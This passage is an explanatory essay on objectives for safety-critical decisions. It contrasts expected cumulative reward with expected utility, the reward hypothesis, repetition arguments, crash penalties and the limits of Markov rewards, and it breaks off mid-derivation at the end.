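# Choosing an objective for safety-critical decisions: the limits of expected cumulative reward and the evidence of the Allais paradox

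## What expected cumulative reward assumes

In planning and machine learning, an objective is the quantity a system uses to rank its possible courses of action. The usual objective is expected cumulative reward. A designer assigns a number to each thing that can happen, and the system adds up the numbers over a whole run and looks for the course of action with the highest average total. This objective is harder to defend when a run can end in disaster, such as a collision or a flooded district, because a rare disaster may hardly change the average. Economists and philosophers have long studied the closely related problem of which ways of choosing between gambles are rational. Their leading answer is expected utility theory. The Allais paradox, a pair of choices that many people make and that the theory cannot accommodate, has been a well-known challenge to it since the early 1950s.

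### Policies, returns and the standard objective

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its decisions by acting and receiving rewards. The program, called the agent, follows a policy, which is a rule that determines its action in each situation. Researchers usually describe the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each possible next state given the present state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent reached the present state.

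The total reward over one run is the return. Chance affects which states follow, so the return is a random quantity, and each policy has its own distribution of returns. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the agent's goal as the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. With discounting included, the quantity to maximise is

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,r_t\right]$$

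Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the last step, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over everything that can happen under that policy, weighted by probability.

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks rewards that arrive later. Murphy explains that it keeps the total finite when a run has no end and favours reaching a goal sooner. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. Discounting also amounts to assuming that the run has a probability of $1-\gamma$ of stopping at each step. In safety-critical decisions, it reduces the weight of distant disasters. At 0.99, a loss of 2,000 that is 500 steps away counts for about 13 now. If a run has a known, finite length, the designer can avoid this by setting $\gamma$ to 1.

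### Two routes

Suppose a vehicle can take a fast route or a slow one, and rewards are not discounted. The fast route returns 100 with probability 0.99 and −2,000, for a serious crash, with probability 0.01. The slow route always returns 70. Decision theorists call a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities a lottery, so a choice between policies is a choice between lotteries over returns. The fast route's expected return is 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 2,000 = 79, compared with 70 for the slow route. A system that maximises expected reward therefore takes the fast route every time it faces this choice.

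| | Fast route | Slow route |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a return of 100 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Probability of a return of 70 | 0 | 1 |
| Probability of a return of −2,000 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Mean return | 79 | 70 |
| Median return | 100 | 70 |
| Standard deviation | about 209 | 0 |
| Worst return | −2,000 | 70 |

The fast route's expected return of 79 is an average of a result slightly better than the slow route's and one far worse, so no single run returns 79. Many other lotteries have the same mean. A third route that always returned 79 would score the same, as would a fourth that returned 100 except for a one-in-a-million chance of losing 20,999,900. A planner that ranks by the mean would rank these routes equally, although few people responsible for the vehicle would consider them equally good.

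Wang and Chapman (2021), in *Risk-averse autonomous systems*, call this way of ranking risk-neutral and say its key limitation is that it ignores everything about the distribution except the mean. Their examples of systems where this matters include stormwater networks, which must not overflow, and cancer treatments, which must control a tumour without too much harm to healthy tissue. The traditional engineering alternative ranks each option by its worst possible outcome. Of the two routes, it ranks the slow one higher, even if the chance of a crash falls to one in a billion. Wang and Chapman add that worst-case design normally needs firm bounds on what can go wrong, which not every application has. Many other rules, called risk measures, fall between these two extremes and take more of the distribution into account. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions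 with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, treat the standard objective as a special case of this larger family, in which the designer may optimise a statistic of the return distribution other than its average.

The pattern also appears in simulated missions. *Risk-Sensitive Mission Planning for Multi-Target On-Orbit Inspection via Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two policies for inspecting several targets in orbit, where some inspections carry a high risk of failure. One policy was trained on mean return alone, and the other on mean return less a penalty for variance. Over 12,000 evaluations, the risk-neutral policy ended with a negative return, a mission loss, in 12.9% of cases, against 7.5% for the cautious one. Its worst return was −22.6, against −14.8. The cautious policy's mean return was about a quarter lower, mostly because it missed the high returns of risky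 inspections that succeed. An operator might reasonably choose either policy, but someone who saw only the two means would see no reason to choose the cautious one.

### Expected utility and its axioms

Why should anyone rank lotteries by an average at all? The best-known argument comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who in the 1940s worked out which preferences an average can represent. The average in their theory is of utility, a number that measures how good an outcome is to the person choosing. For a lottery $L$ that yields outcome $O_k$ with probability $p_k$, the expected utility is

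$$EU(L)=\sum_k p_k\,u(O_k)$$

If $u$ equals the return, expected utility and expected reward are the same, so Murphy presents reward maximisation as an instance of maximising expected utility. In general the two differ, because $u$ may be curved so that a large loss lowers utility more than proportionally. A person with such a function can prefer the slow route while still maximising average utility.

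Von Neumann and Morgenstern started from preferences between lotteries and imposed four axioms on them. Completeness means that for any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that someone who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, must rank A at least as high as C.

Continuity requires that if B lies between A and C in preference, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. This implies that even a terrible outcome can be worth risking if its probability is small enough, so a rule that forbids any chance of a disaster, however slight, breaks the axiom. Many people balk at this when the bad outcome is their own death and the prize is $10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) replies that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, despite the tiny chance of being killed.

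The Allais choices bear on the independence axiom. In an example from *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023), someone who prefers an apple to a banana is offered two coins with the same chance of heads. One coin gives an apple on heads, the other gives a banana, and both give chocolate on tails. Independence requires the person to prefer the apple coin, whatever the chance of heads, because the chocolate is the same for both. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) presents the axiom as a cancellation law, similar to removing the same term from both sides of an inequality. In the vehicle example, which is closer to a safety decision, suppose an operator prefers the slow route and then learns that there is an even chance a storm will cancel the trip, whichever route is planned. Independence requires the operator to still prefer the slow route.

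Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences meet the four axioms if and only if some utility function exists whose expected value ranks lotteries exactly as the person does. The preferences determine this function except for its zero point and unit, which are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale.

The proof also suggests how to measure utility. In the route example, we can give the crash a utility of 0 and the fast arrival a utility of 1. We then ask the operator what chance of a crash would make a gamble between those two outcomes exactly as good as the slow route. If the answer is 1 in 1,000, the slow route has a utility of 0.999. The fast route, with its crash chance of 1 in 100, has an expected utility of 0.99, so the operator takes the slow one. The operator departs from expected reward without breaking any of the axioms. Ordinary risk aversion like this is therefore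 consistent with expected utility, but the Allais choices conflict with it under every possible $u$.

### The reward hypothesis

Reinforcement learning makes a stronger assumption, that utility is a sum of rewards collected step by step. *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* (Taha) traces the general statement of this assumption to the computer scientist Richard Sutton in 2004. Sutton's reward hypothesis is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected value of the cumulative sum of a single number received at each step. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) counts the hypothesis among three dogmas that have shaped modern research in the field.

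Bowling and colleagues tried to settle the hypothesis by finding exactly what it requires. They treat a goal as a preference between lotteries whose outcomes are histories (whole sequences of observations and actions). Given the four axioms, such a preference has a utility function over histories. The hypothesis then holds almost trivially, because one can define the reward for each step as the change in utility it brings. But this reward may depend on everything that has happened since the start, so computing it could require a complete memory of the run. Practical methods instead use a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step.

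The Markov Reward Theorem supplies the missing condition. A preference can be written as an expected sum of Markov rewards, with a discount that may vary from step to step, exactly when it meets the four axioms and a fifth that Bowling and colleagues name temporal γ-indifference. Write $t\cdot A$ for the lottery $A$ with one extra step $t$ placed in front. In terms of utility, the fifth axiom is

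$$u(t\cdot A)-u(t\cdot B)=\gamma(t)\,\bigl(u(A)-u(B)\bigr)$$

Expected cumulative reward assumes that adding the same first step to two futures can shrink the gap in value between them but cannot reverse it. The factor by which the gap shrinks depends only on the step, so it is the same for every pair of futures.

The case without discounting, where $\gamma(t)$ is 1, is the easiest to picture. A coin will decide between a splendid journey and a dreary one, and a ten-minute wait must come before one of the two. A person who meets the condition does not care which journey has the wait attached. Either way there is an even chance of each journey and an even chance of the wait. From this condition and the other four, Bowling and colleagues derive the familiar recursive form, in which the utility of a history equals the reward for its first step plus the discounted utility of the rest:

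$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

The condition excludes goals in which how good the next action is depends on what has already happened. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) had earlier proved, in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, that some tasks have no Markov reward. One such task has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are the two that take a different action in each state. Any reward that made both policies optimal would make both actions optimal in each state, so policies that repeat a single action would also be optimal, even though they are unacceptable. Bowling and colleagues attribute the failure to the fifth axiom.

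Caution about risk can produce the same dependence on the past. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses an action worth 0 or 1. Its objective is the mean return minus a penalty for variance. If the two chance results are equally likely, an agent that always chooses 1 ends with a total of 1 or 2, for a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. An agent that chooses the opposite of its first reward always ends with exactly 1. Once the penalty exceeds 2 per unit of variance, choosing the opposite scores higher, but the agent can do this only if it remembers its first reward. Bowling and colleagues attribute this to the fifth axiom and suggest adding the earlier reward to the description of the state.

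That repair recovers the best policy in the example, but the whole ranking still falls outside the theorem because a penalty on variance can also violate independence. With a penalty of 3, the objective ranks a sure 1 above a sure 0, but a sure 0 above an even chance of 1 or 0. Hard limits on expected harm have a similar defect. Bowling and colleagues show that maximising one reward while keeping the expected total of another above a threshold can violate both independence and continuity, since mixing in a third lottery may bring a forbidden option back within the limit.

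Even when a goal meets all five conditions, the designer still has to choose the reward numbers. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, point out that a reward of 7 means nothing apart from the preferences it represents. The theorem derives rewards from preferences, but designers commonly write down the rewards first and so commit to whatever preferences those imply. If a designer assigns 100 to completing the fast route, 70 to the other route and −2,000 to a crash, maximising the average means accepting any crash risk below 1 in 70 to gain 30 points, because $100-2{,}100p$ stays above 70 until $p$ reaches that value. An operator who would refuse the fast route at a risk of 1 in 100 may still satisfy every axiom and have a valid reward function, but with different numbers.

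## When repetition makes the average the right target

Repetition is the best practical reason to rank options by their average reward. A designer should therefore check how often the decision will recur, and whether those who bear the losses can absorb them and carry on, before replacing expected reward with a more cautious objective.

The argument rests on the law of large numbers. If someone repeats a gamble many times and the results are independent, the average result will almost certainly be close to the expected value. On the fast route, the standard deviation of the average return per trip falls from about 209 for a single trip to about 21 over 100 trips and about 2 over 10,000. The last figure is small compared with the gap of 9 between the two routes' means.

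One hundred slow trips return 7,000 in total. One hundred fast trips return 10,000, less 2,100 for each crash, so the fast route returns more if there is at most one crash, which has a probability of about 0.74. Over 10,000 trips, the fast route returns more with up to 142 crashes. The expected number is 100, and the probability of more than 142 is about 3 in 100,000. An operator who can treat crashes purely as a cost, such as a company running cheap, uncrewed delivery vehicles on private land, has little reason to choose the slow route.

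Agents that operate indefinitely repeat their decisions more than any other agents. In *Ergodic Risk Measures*, Rojas and Lee (2025) report that researchers have studied such agents almost exclusively with objectives based on expected long-run performance. They propose alternatives that depend on more than the mean.

### When a disaster ends the run

These figures assume that the vehicle is back on the road after every crash. Suppose instead that the first crash ends all trips, because it destroys the vehicle or costs the operator its licence. A designer can represent this in a Markov decision process with an absorbing state, which the system never leaves and which yields no further reward. The chance of completing 100 fast trips without a crash is then only 0.37. The expected number of trips, including the one that ends in a crash, is

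$$\frac{1-0.99^{100}}{0.01}\approx 63.4$$

Each trip made on the fast route is worth 79 on average, and the expected total is about 5,008, compared with 7,000 for the slow route. Maximizing expected reward now means choosing the slow route. The fast route still has the higher expected total if the operator plans 25 trips or fewer, but that total can never exceed 7,900, while the slow route adds 70 with every trip.

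Some failures that people blame on using the expectation are therefore failures to model ruin, a loss that rules out any later gain. If a designer trains a system on single trips and supplies a new vehicle after every crash, the system cannot learn that a crash also prevents all the trips that would have followed. Discounting does not correct this, because it applies the same chance of stopping to both routes, whereas here only the fast route can end the run.

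Modelling ruin also has a limit, because it counts only the rewards that the system loses. If the planner can switch routes during the 100 trips, the plan with the highest expected total takes the slow route for the first 87 and the fast route for the last 13. By then the remaining trips are worth less than 900 points, so a 1% chance of losing them lowers the expected total by less than the 9 points that the fast route gains. An operator who finds a crash on the last trip as unacceptable as one on the first needs a larger penalty for the crash or a different objective.

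### Samuelson's wager

The economist Paul Samuelson made the best-known attack on the appeal to repetition in *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963). He offered some colleagues a bet on a coin toss that would win them $200 or lose them $100. One refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would accept 100 such bets. Those 100 bets have an expected gain of $5,000, and he would lose money overall only if he won 33 tosses or fewer, which has a probability of about 1 in 2,300.

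Samuelson proved that this pair of answers is inconsistent for a person who maximises expected utility and would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth the series could lead to. The proof works backwards from the last toss. After 99 tosses, such a person would refuse another whatever had happened so far, so 100 tosses are worse than 99. The same reasoning rules out the 99th toss, and so on back to the first. The series makes a loss improbable, but the largest possible loss grows from $100 to $10,000, and the expected utility calculation includes that loss.

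Samuelson thought the colleague was looking only at the probability of coming out ahead. Choosing bets by that probability alone, as a general rule, leads to strange choices. The rule recommends a bet with a 51% chance of winning a million dollars and a 49% chance of losing a million. It can also rank bet X above Y, Y above Z, and Z above X.

The theorem depends heavily on the premise that the colleague would refuse the bet at every wealth the series could reach, from $9,900 below his present wealth to $19,800 above it. *Risk aversion and the long run* (Thoma 2019) shows that, under this premise, if he were $2,000 richer, an extra dollar could be worth to him at most 0.2% of what a dollar just below his present wealth is worth. Few people's valuation of an extra dollar changes so fast. Without the premise, an expected-utility maximiser can refuse one bet and accept the series, a result Thoma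 credits to *Adding Risks* (Ross 1999). Samuelson had warned in a footnote against stretching the theorem too far.

Repetition leads some risk-averse agents, but not all, to choose the option with the better average, and the number of repetitions needed depends on the agent's utility function. Wilkinson's *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* compares curing one person of blindness for certain with a 1 in 100 chance of curing 101 people. An agent whose utility is the square root of the number cured prefers the certain cure until the choice recurs more than 2,540 times. With a logarithmic function, the switch comes at 5,060. With an exponential function, past wins and losses do not affect the agent's willingness to bet, and it never switches.

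Samuelson advised dividing a risk instead of adding more of the same size. The colleague should have asked for 100 bets of $2 against $1, which together have the same expected gain as the original bet, $50, but a standard deviation of $15 instead of $150. An insurer that doubles the number of ships it covers also doubles its largest possible loss, and the risk to each of its owners falls only if more owners share it. Samuelson also pointed out that a casino, even with the odds in its favour, can reduce the chance that a run of bad luck will ruin it but never to zero.

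### A lifetime or a fleet of decisions

Few people face exactly the same bet 100 times, but everyone makes many risky choices. Thoma applies the long-run argument to this whole series. The target is risk-weighted expected utility, the philosopher Lara Buchak's version of rank-dependent utility, a family of theories that weight outcomes by rank as well as by probability. In one simple case, the agent values money evenly but squares the probability of doing better than the worst outcome. Samuelson's single bet is then worth

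$$-100+0.5^2\times 300=-25$$

so the agent refuses it. The same method values three bets together at about +9, so the agent accepts the package. As the series grows, the value per bet approaches the ordinary average.

*Risk Aversion and the Long Run* concludes that a person who makes one plan for a lifetime of small gambles, and keeps to it, will choose nearly as an expected-utility maximiser would, which in this example means following the average. Someone who judges each gamble on its own will refuse every one and give up an almost certain gain. Defenders of risk-weighted utility could let people choose how far ahead to plan, but Thoma objects that the theory would then give little guidance, because the same attitude to risk could justify either taking the gambles or refusing them.

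Wilkinson replies that long-run results describe only the limit as the number of gambles grows. However many other gambles a person will face, the risk-averse theories will still disagree with the average about some decision with high enough stakes. Such decisions may also come only once, as when a political leader decides whether to start a war. This matters for safety because a disaster may be larger than anything else the decision-maker will ever face, leaving no comparable gambles to offset it.

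A designer may face many more repetitions than a user does. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, imagines an automated rescue centre that can send a team to one of two accidents. The team will certainly save one person at the first, and has an even chance of saving three at the second. A human coordinator who faced this choice once could reasonably choose the first. But a designer who settles 100 such cases in advance would save 150 people on average by always choosing the second, compared with 100 by always choosing the first. The chance of saving fewer than 100 by always choosing the second is below 0.5%. Thoma therefore finds risk neutrality reasonable from the designer's standpoint and risk aversion reasonable from the user's, and considers it a hard question which standpoint an artificial agent should take.

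The designer's case assumes that the outcomes are independent, but vehicles or rescue centres that run the same software can fail together. Suppose a fleet of 100 vehicles takes the fast route, and a shared fault has a 1% chance of making them all crash on the same day. The expected total is still 7,900, but the fleet now either earns 10,000 or, with probability 0.01, loses 200,000. Adding vehicles increases the possible loss without reducing its probability.

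### Spreading a loss over many people

A public body may be able to ignore risk even in a decision it makes only once, if it can divide the loss among enough people. The economists Arrow and Lind made this argument in 1970 about public investment. Suppose a project's return has variance $\sigma^2$ and the government shares it equally among $n$ taxpayers. The variance of each share is $\sigma^2/n^2$. For small risks, the amount a person would pay to avoid the uncertainty is roughly proportional to the variance, so the total cost of risk across all taxpayers is about

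$$n\times\frac{a}{2}\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n^2}=\frac{a\,\sigma^2}{2n}$$

where $a$ measures how averse each person is to risk. This total shrinks towards zero as the population grows, leaving only the expected return to consider. In the passage that Gardner (1979), in *The Arrow-Lind Theorem in a Continuum Economy*, quotes, Arrow and Lind attribute the result to spreading each risk over many people, not to holding many projects whose results offset one another.

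Foldes and Rees, in *A Note on the Arrow-Lind Theorem* (1977), consider the theorem's conditions so strict that it rarely applies. The project's return must be independent of people's other income, but returns on infrastructure tend to rise and fall with the economy. Each person's share must also become negligible, which doesn't happen with public goods that everyone enjoys in full, or with costs that fall on a small group. Arrow and Lind avoided the problem of concentrated costs by assuming that the government compensates every loss, which they acknowledged was unrealistic.

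In safety decisions, the weakest assumption is that losses can be shared among many people. After a flood, a government can spread the cost of rebuilding over millions of taxpayers, but it cannot spread the deaths that way. A water authority could reasonably be risk-neutral about repair bills without being risk-neutral about drownings.

Even when only money is at stake, economists disagree about the theorem. Lucas, in *Reflections on What Financial Economics Can and Can’t Teach Us*, argues that certain risks impose a real cost on society that most policymakers leave out. This supports judging public projects by risk-adjusted returns, as private investors do. Spackman (2025) rejects the comparison with private investors, arguing that the costs of taxation are almost wholly different in kind from those of raising money from shareholders.

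### Gains and losses that compound

In the route example, rewards add up from trip to trip. Gains and losses on an investment multiply instead, because a loss leaves less to invest next time. Suppose a bet on a fair coin increases the stake by 50% on heads and reduces it by 40% on tails. A person who stakes everything each round has an expected gain of 5% per round. But one head and one tail multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so in the long run wealth shrinks by about 5% per round. The table shows the results of 100 rounds for someone who starts with $100.

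| Share of wealth staked each round | Mean final wealth | Median final wealth | Chance of ending ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | about $13,150 | $0.52 | 14% |
| Half | about $1,181 | $100 | 46% |
| A quarter | about $346 | $186 | 69% |

The mean is highest for the person who stakes everything, but only because a few extremely lucky runs pull it up. The law of large numbers still holds here, but it applies to the logarithm of wealth, because the logarithms of successive gains and losses add up. The long-run growth rate is therefore

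$$g=\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{W_{t+1}}{W_t}\right]$$

where $W_t$ is wealth after round $t$. John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, proposed in 1956 that a gambler should choose the stake with the highest growth rate. For an even-money bet that wins with probability $p$, Elm Wealth (2016) gives the best fraction of wealth to stake as $2p-1$, or 20% for a coin that wins 60% of the time. For the coin in the table, the best fraction is a quarter. Kelly's rule also guards against ruin. It never accepts a stake that could reduce wealth to zero, because the logarithm falls without limit as wealth approaches zero. In the terms of expected utility, Kelly's gambler simply has a logarithmic utility function.

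The physicist Ole Peters has developed this idea into a broader programme called ergodicity economics. A quantity is ergodic if its average over one long run equals its average across many parallel runs. Wealth in the coin game is not ergodic, since the average across gamblers grows while almost every individual gambler is eventually ruined. Peters therefore looks for a transformation of wealth whose changes are ergodic, and maximises its average growth. *On The Independence Axiom*, an essay by a supporter, explains that the transformation is wealth itself when gains add up and the logarithm of wealth when they multiply. Attitudes to risk then follow from how wealth changes over time, with no need to assume a personal taste for caution.

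The essay also argues that such an agent breaks the independence axiom, because its utility function changes with the type of gamble. But the agent breaks the axiom only when it compares gambles of different types. Within one type, it maximises the expectation of a single utility function, so it satisfies independence and cannot make the Allais choices.

Economists' main objection to growth-rate maximisation is that not everyone wants the highest growth rate. Samuelson made this objection in a later paper on what he called the fallacy of maximising the geometric mean, another name for the same goal. A person whose utility is the square root of wealth does best by staking half their wealth on the coin every round, however many rounds there are, even though the growth rate at that stake is zero. Kelly's gambler will almost certainly end up richer in a long enough series, but this person gives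 more weight to the rare large wins, which is consistent with expected utility theory.

*In this particular battle between physicists and economists* (2020), by a statistician who sides with the economists against Peters, adds that a toy bet leaves out what the money is for. It contrasts a middle-class American who bets the $100 in his wallet with a poor farmer who has no other cash. Growth-rate maximisation can allow for this difference only if the model includes everything else each of them owns or can earn. The method suits an investor who has a single fund, plays many rounds and loses in proportion to the stake. A pedestrian's injury can't be measured as a share of a fund, so the designer of the vehicle still has to decide how much that harm should count.

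## Trying a larger penalty or a curved utility first

A designer who thinks maximizing expected reward allows too much risk of disaster can keep the expectation and change the numbers that go into it, either by raising the penalty for a disaster or by passing the whole return through a utility function in which losses weigh more than equal gains. Raising the penalty requires no change to the planning or learning software, so it makes sense to try it first. The curved utility function was proposed nearly three centuries ago to resolve the St. Petersburg paradox, a puzzle about a coin-tossing game.

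### The St. Petersburg game

In the St. Petersburg game, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The first toss adds ½ × $2 = $1 to the expected winnings, the second adds ¼ × $4 = $1, and every later toss adds another dollar. The expected winnings are therefore infinite, so someone who ranks options by expected winnings should pay any finite price to play, even though the chance of winning $4 or less is 75%. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli described an early version in 1713. The entry also notes that many commentators agree with the philosopher Ian Hacking's estimate that few people would pay even $25 to play.

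Gabriel Cramér in 1728 and Daniel Bernoulli in 1738 proposed almost the same answer. An extra dollar matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, so the player should average the usefulness of the winnings and not the winnings themselves. Bernoulli measured usefulness by the logarithm. For a player with no other wealth, the expected utility is

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{2^n}\ln 2^n = 2\ln 2=\ln 4$$

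which makes the game exactly as good as a sure $4.

The problem returns if the prizes grow faster. For example, if the game pays $e^{2^n}$ dollars, the expected logarithm of the payoff is infinite. The economist Kenneth Arrow concluded that a rational agent's utility function must be bounded. The same reasoning applies to losses, because if utility has no lower bound, a sufficiently terrible outcome can dominate a decision at any probability above zero.

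### How curvature produces caution

A utility function is concave if its graph bends downward, so each extra unit of return adds less utility than the one before. An agent with such a function prefers a sure return to any gamble with the same mean, and sometimes to a gamble with a higher mean. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of a choice between $900,000 for certain and a 50% chance of $2,000,000. The gamble has the higher mean, but if utility is the square root of the return, the sure sum has a utility of about 949 and the gamble has an expected utility of about 707.

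Researchers often use the exponential function

$$u(x)=1-e^{-\alpha x}$$

where a larger $\alpha$ means more caution. In the choice between the two routes, an agent with exponential utility takes the slow one once $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.00033. At $\alpha$ = 0.001, the fast route is only as good as a sure return of about 31, a figure that economists call its certainty equivalent and that the entropic risk measure reports directly.

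This choice has only three possible outcomes, so a larger penalty can do everything a curved function can do here. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.001 leads to the same choice as keeping the two safe arrivals at 100 and 70 and lowering the crash from −2,000 to about −6,960.

### Who sets the penalty, and how

If a crash counts for $-D$, the two routes are equally good when

$$0.99\times 100-0.01\,D=70$$

which gives $D$ = 2,900. The slow route therefore wins once the crash counts for less than −2,900. For other crash probabilities $p$, the break-even penalty is $30/p-100$, so a designer can work backwards from the highest risk that the operator would accept for a gain of 30 points. An operator who draws the line at 1 in 10,000 needs a penalty of 299,900.

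Designers seldom work this way. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes collision penalties for autonomous driving that designers set by hand, sometimes scaled by the damage or by the vehicle's speed at impact. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) asked researchers how they chose their reward functions. All eight teams that described their process had adjusted the function by trial and error until the trained vehicle behaved satisfactorily.

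Knox and colleagues then tested nine published reward functions by finding the crash rate at which driving would score the same as staying parked. Seven gave a higher score to a drive that crashes halfway than to a car that never moves. Even under the strictest of the nine, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as the researchers' estimate for a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17 and still score at least as well as a parked car. One of the functions came from a racing video game, where a lax standard does no harm, but that justification doesn't apply to the other eight.

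A practical reason for low penalties is that a vehicle crashes often early in training, and a heavy penalty can teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest fixing the true penalty before training, then raising the penalty used in training towards it as the driving improves. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar trade-off in simulation, where small penalties led to unsafe behaviour and large ones slowed learning.

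They also derived a penalty large enough that every optimal policy makes the probability of disaster as low as possible. Their setting is a task without discounting in which every run eventually ends, either safely or in an unsafe state. The threshold is the smaller of the lowest ordinary reward and

$$(R_{\min}-R_{\max})\,\frac{D}{C}$$

Here $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest rewards for a step, $D$ now stands for the longest expected time to the end of a run, and $C$ measures how much the choice of policy can change the chance of ending safely. With rewards between −1 and 1, a $D$ of 50 steps and a $C$ of 0.1, the penalty must exceed 1,000. An agent that has little control over whether a run ends safely needs a larger penalty, because a small improvement in safety has to outweigh everything the agent could earn by taking the risk.

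*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) derives a similar threshold for discounted rewards. It assumes that an unsafe action leads to disaster within a known number of steps, and that a safe action leaves the agent able to avoid disaster forever. The penalty must then be large enough that even the highest possible rewards before the disaster cannot make up for it.

Minimising the probability of disaster is a stricter goal than most operators have. Suppose the slow route also has a crash probability of 1 in 10,000, and the vehicle can stay parked for a return of 0. The vehicle takes the fast route if the crash penalty is below about 2,930 and stays parked if it is above about 699,930. An operator who wants it to take the slow route has to choose a penalty between those values, which requires judging how much a crash matters compared with a delivery.

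Governments already publish such a judgement for deaths, called the value of a statistical life. It is the total amount people would pay for small reductions in their risk of dying that together prevent one expected death. In an example from the Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations*, 100,000 people would each pay an average of $50 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk, which gives a value of $5 million. The US Department of Transportation uses $14.2 million for 2025. At that value, a route that adds a one-in-a-million risk of death is worth taking only if it saves more than $14.20 in time or other costs. Knox and colleagues suggest measuring every effect of driving in money, so that the designer can add the effects up without inventing weights.

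These figures are uncertain and politically contested. *Standard RIA Values 2025*, from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), gives a central value of $13.6 million, with a range from $6.3 million to $20.7 million. Feldscher (2026) reported in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* that in January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency decided to stop calculating the economic value of health benefits when it sets pollution limits. A vehicle's designer who adopts one of these figures is making a public policy choice, and should state the figure and its source.

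A fixed penalty per death or crash also leaves the system risk-neutral about how many occur. The fleet of 100 vehicles on the fast route has one expected crash per day whether its vehicles fail independently or all together, so any fixed penalty per crash scores the two cases equally. A concave function of the fleet's total return gives a lower score to the case where all the vehicles fail together.

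### What belongs in the utility function

A utility function can express any preference that meets the four axioms. If the outcomes are whole histories, as they are for Bowling and colleagues, utility can also depend on who was hurt or whether the vehicle gave a warning.

On the orthodox view in decision theory, there is no room for a separate attitude to risk, because utilities already reflect which chances a person would take to get one outcome rather than another. For example, the operator of the vehicle names the crash risk that would make a gamble as good as the slow route. Penalising the spread of utilities as well would count the same caution twice.

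Critics such as Lara Buchak reply that the curve mixes up how much outcomes matter with how much a person dislikes leaving them to chance. On the orthodox view, the rescue coordinator who prefers one certain rescue to an even chance of three must value three rescues at less than twice the value of one. The coordinator may answer that every life counts the same and that they chose the one rescue because it was certain. Both explanations fit this single choice. Distinguishing them requires a pattern of choices that no utility function fits, such as the Allais choices.

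### Why step-by-step rewards cannot carry the curve

An agent needs the total reward for the whole run to apply a curved utility function. Standard software works with Markov rewards, one step at a time, so a designer who wants to keep using that software has to find another Markov reward whose sum reproduces the curved utility.

Skalse and Abate prove that this is impossible in general. Let $G_1$ and $G_2$ be the discounted returns under two Markov rewards, with the same discount factor of at least 0.5. If the two returns rank every possible trajectory in the same order, then

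$$G_1=b\,G_2+a$$

for some constants $a$ and $b$, with $b$ above zero. Such a change of scale and zero point is called affine, and it leaves attitudes to risk exactly as they were. The theorem rules out the exponential, logarithmic, power and quadratic functions, which cover most of the utility functions that economists use for risk aversion.

Suppose a Markov reward ranked all policies in the same order as the expected curved utility, in every environment. Utility rises with the return, so the new reward would have to rank trajectories that happen for certain in the order of their original returns. By the theorem, the new return would then be an affine function of the original one, so an agent that maximised the average new return would again be risk-neutral.

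The difficulty, as with the variance penalty, is that a cautious agent's best action can depend on what it has already collected. Suppose a delivery vehicle reaches a depot after earning either 0 or 100, and its utility is the square root of its final total. It can now take a job that pays 10, or one that pays 25 half the time and nothing otherwise.

| Already collected | Expected utility of the sure 10 | Expected utility of the gamble | Better choice |
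|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.16 | 2.50 | Sure 10 |
| 100 | 10.49 | 10.59 | Gamble |

The depot and the jobs are the same in both cases, but the better choice differs. An agent that maximises the expected sum of Markov rewards compares only what each job adds from here on, so it has no reason to choose differently. It could choose differently if the designer added the reward collected so far to the state.

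A weaker goal, making one particular policy come out best, is easy to meet if that policy takes a fixed action in each state. The designer can give the agent a Markov reward for following it. But the designer must then know the best policy in advance. Skalse and Abate also point out that training seldom finds the exact optimum in a complex environment, so the reward has to rank the imperfect policies correctly as well.

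They note an exception for environments shaped like a tree, where only one path leads to each state. Each state then records its own history, so the designer can build any utility curve into the reward. The single choice between two routes has this shape, which is why a larger penalty was enough there. In a larger environment, the designer would need a detailed map of every path, and the same reward would produce different behaviour in a different environment.

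The exponential function can also escape if the designer gives up the constant discount. Past rewards multiply the stakes of every option by the same factor, so without discounting they never change the choice. For a step $t$ with reward $r$, followed by a history $h$,

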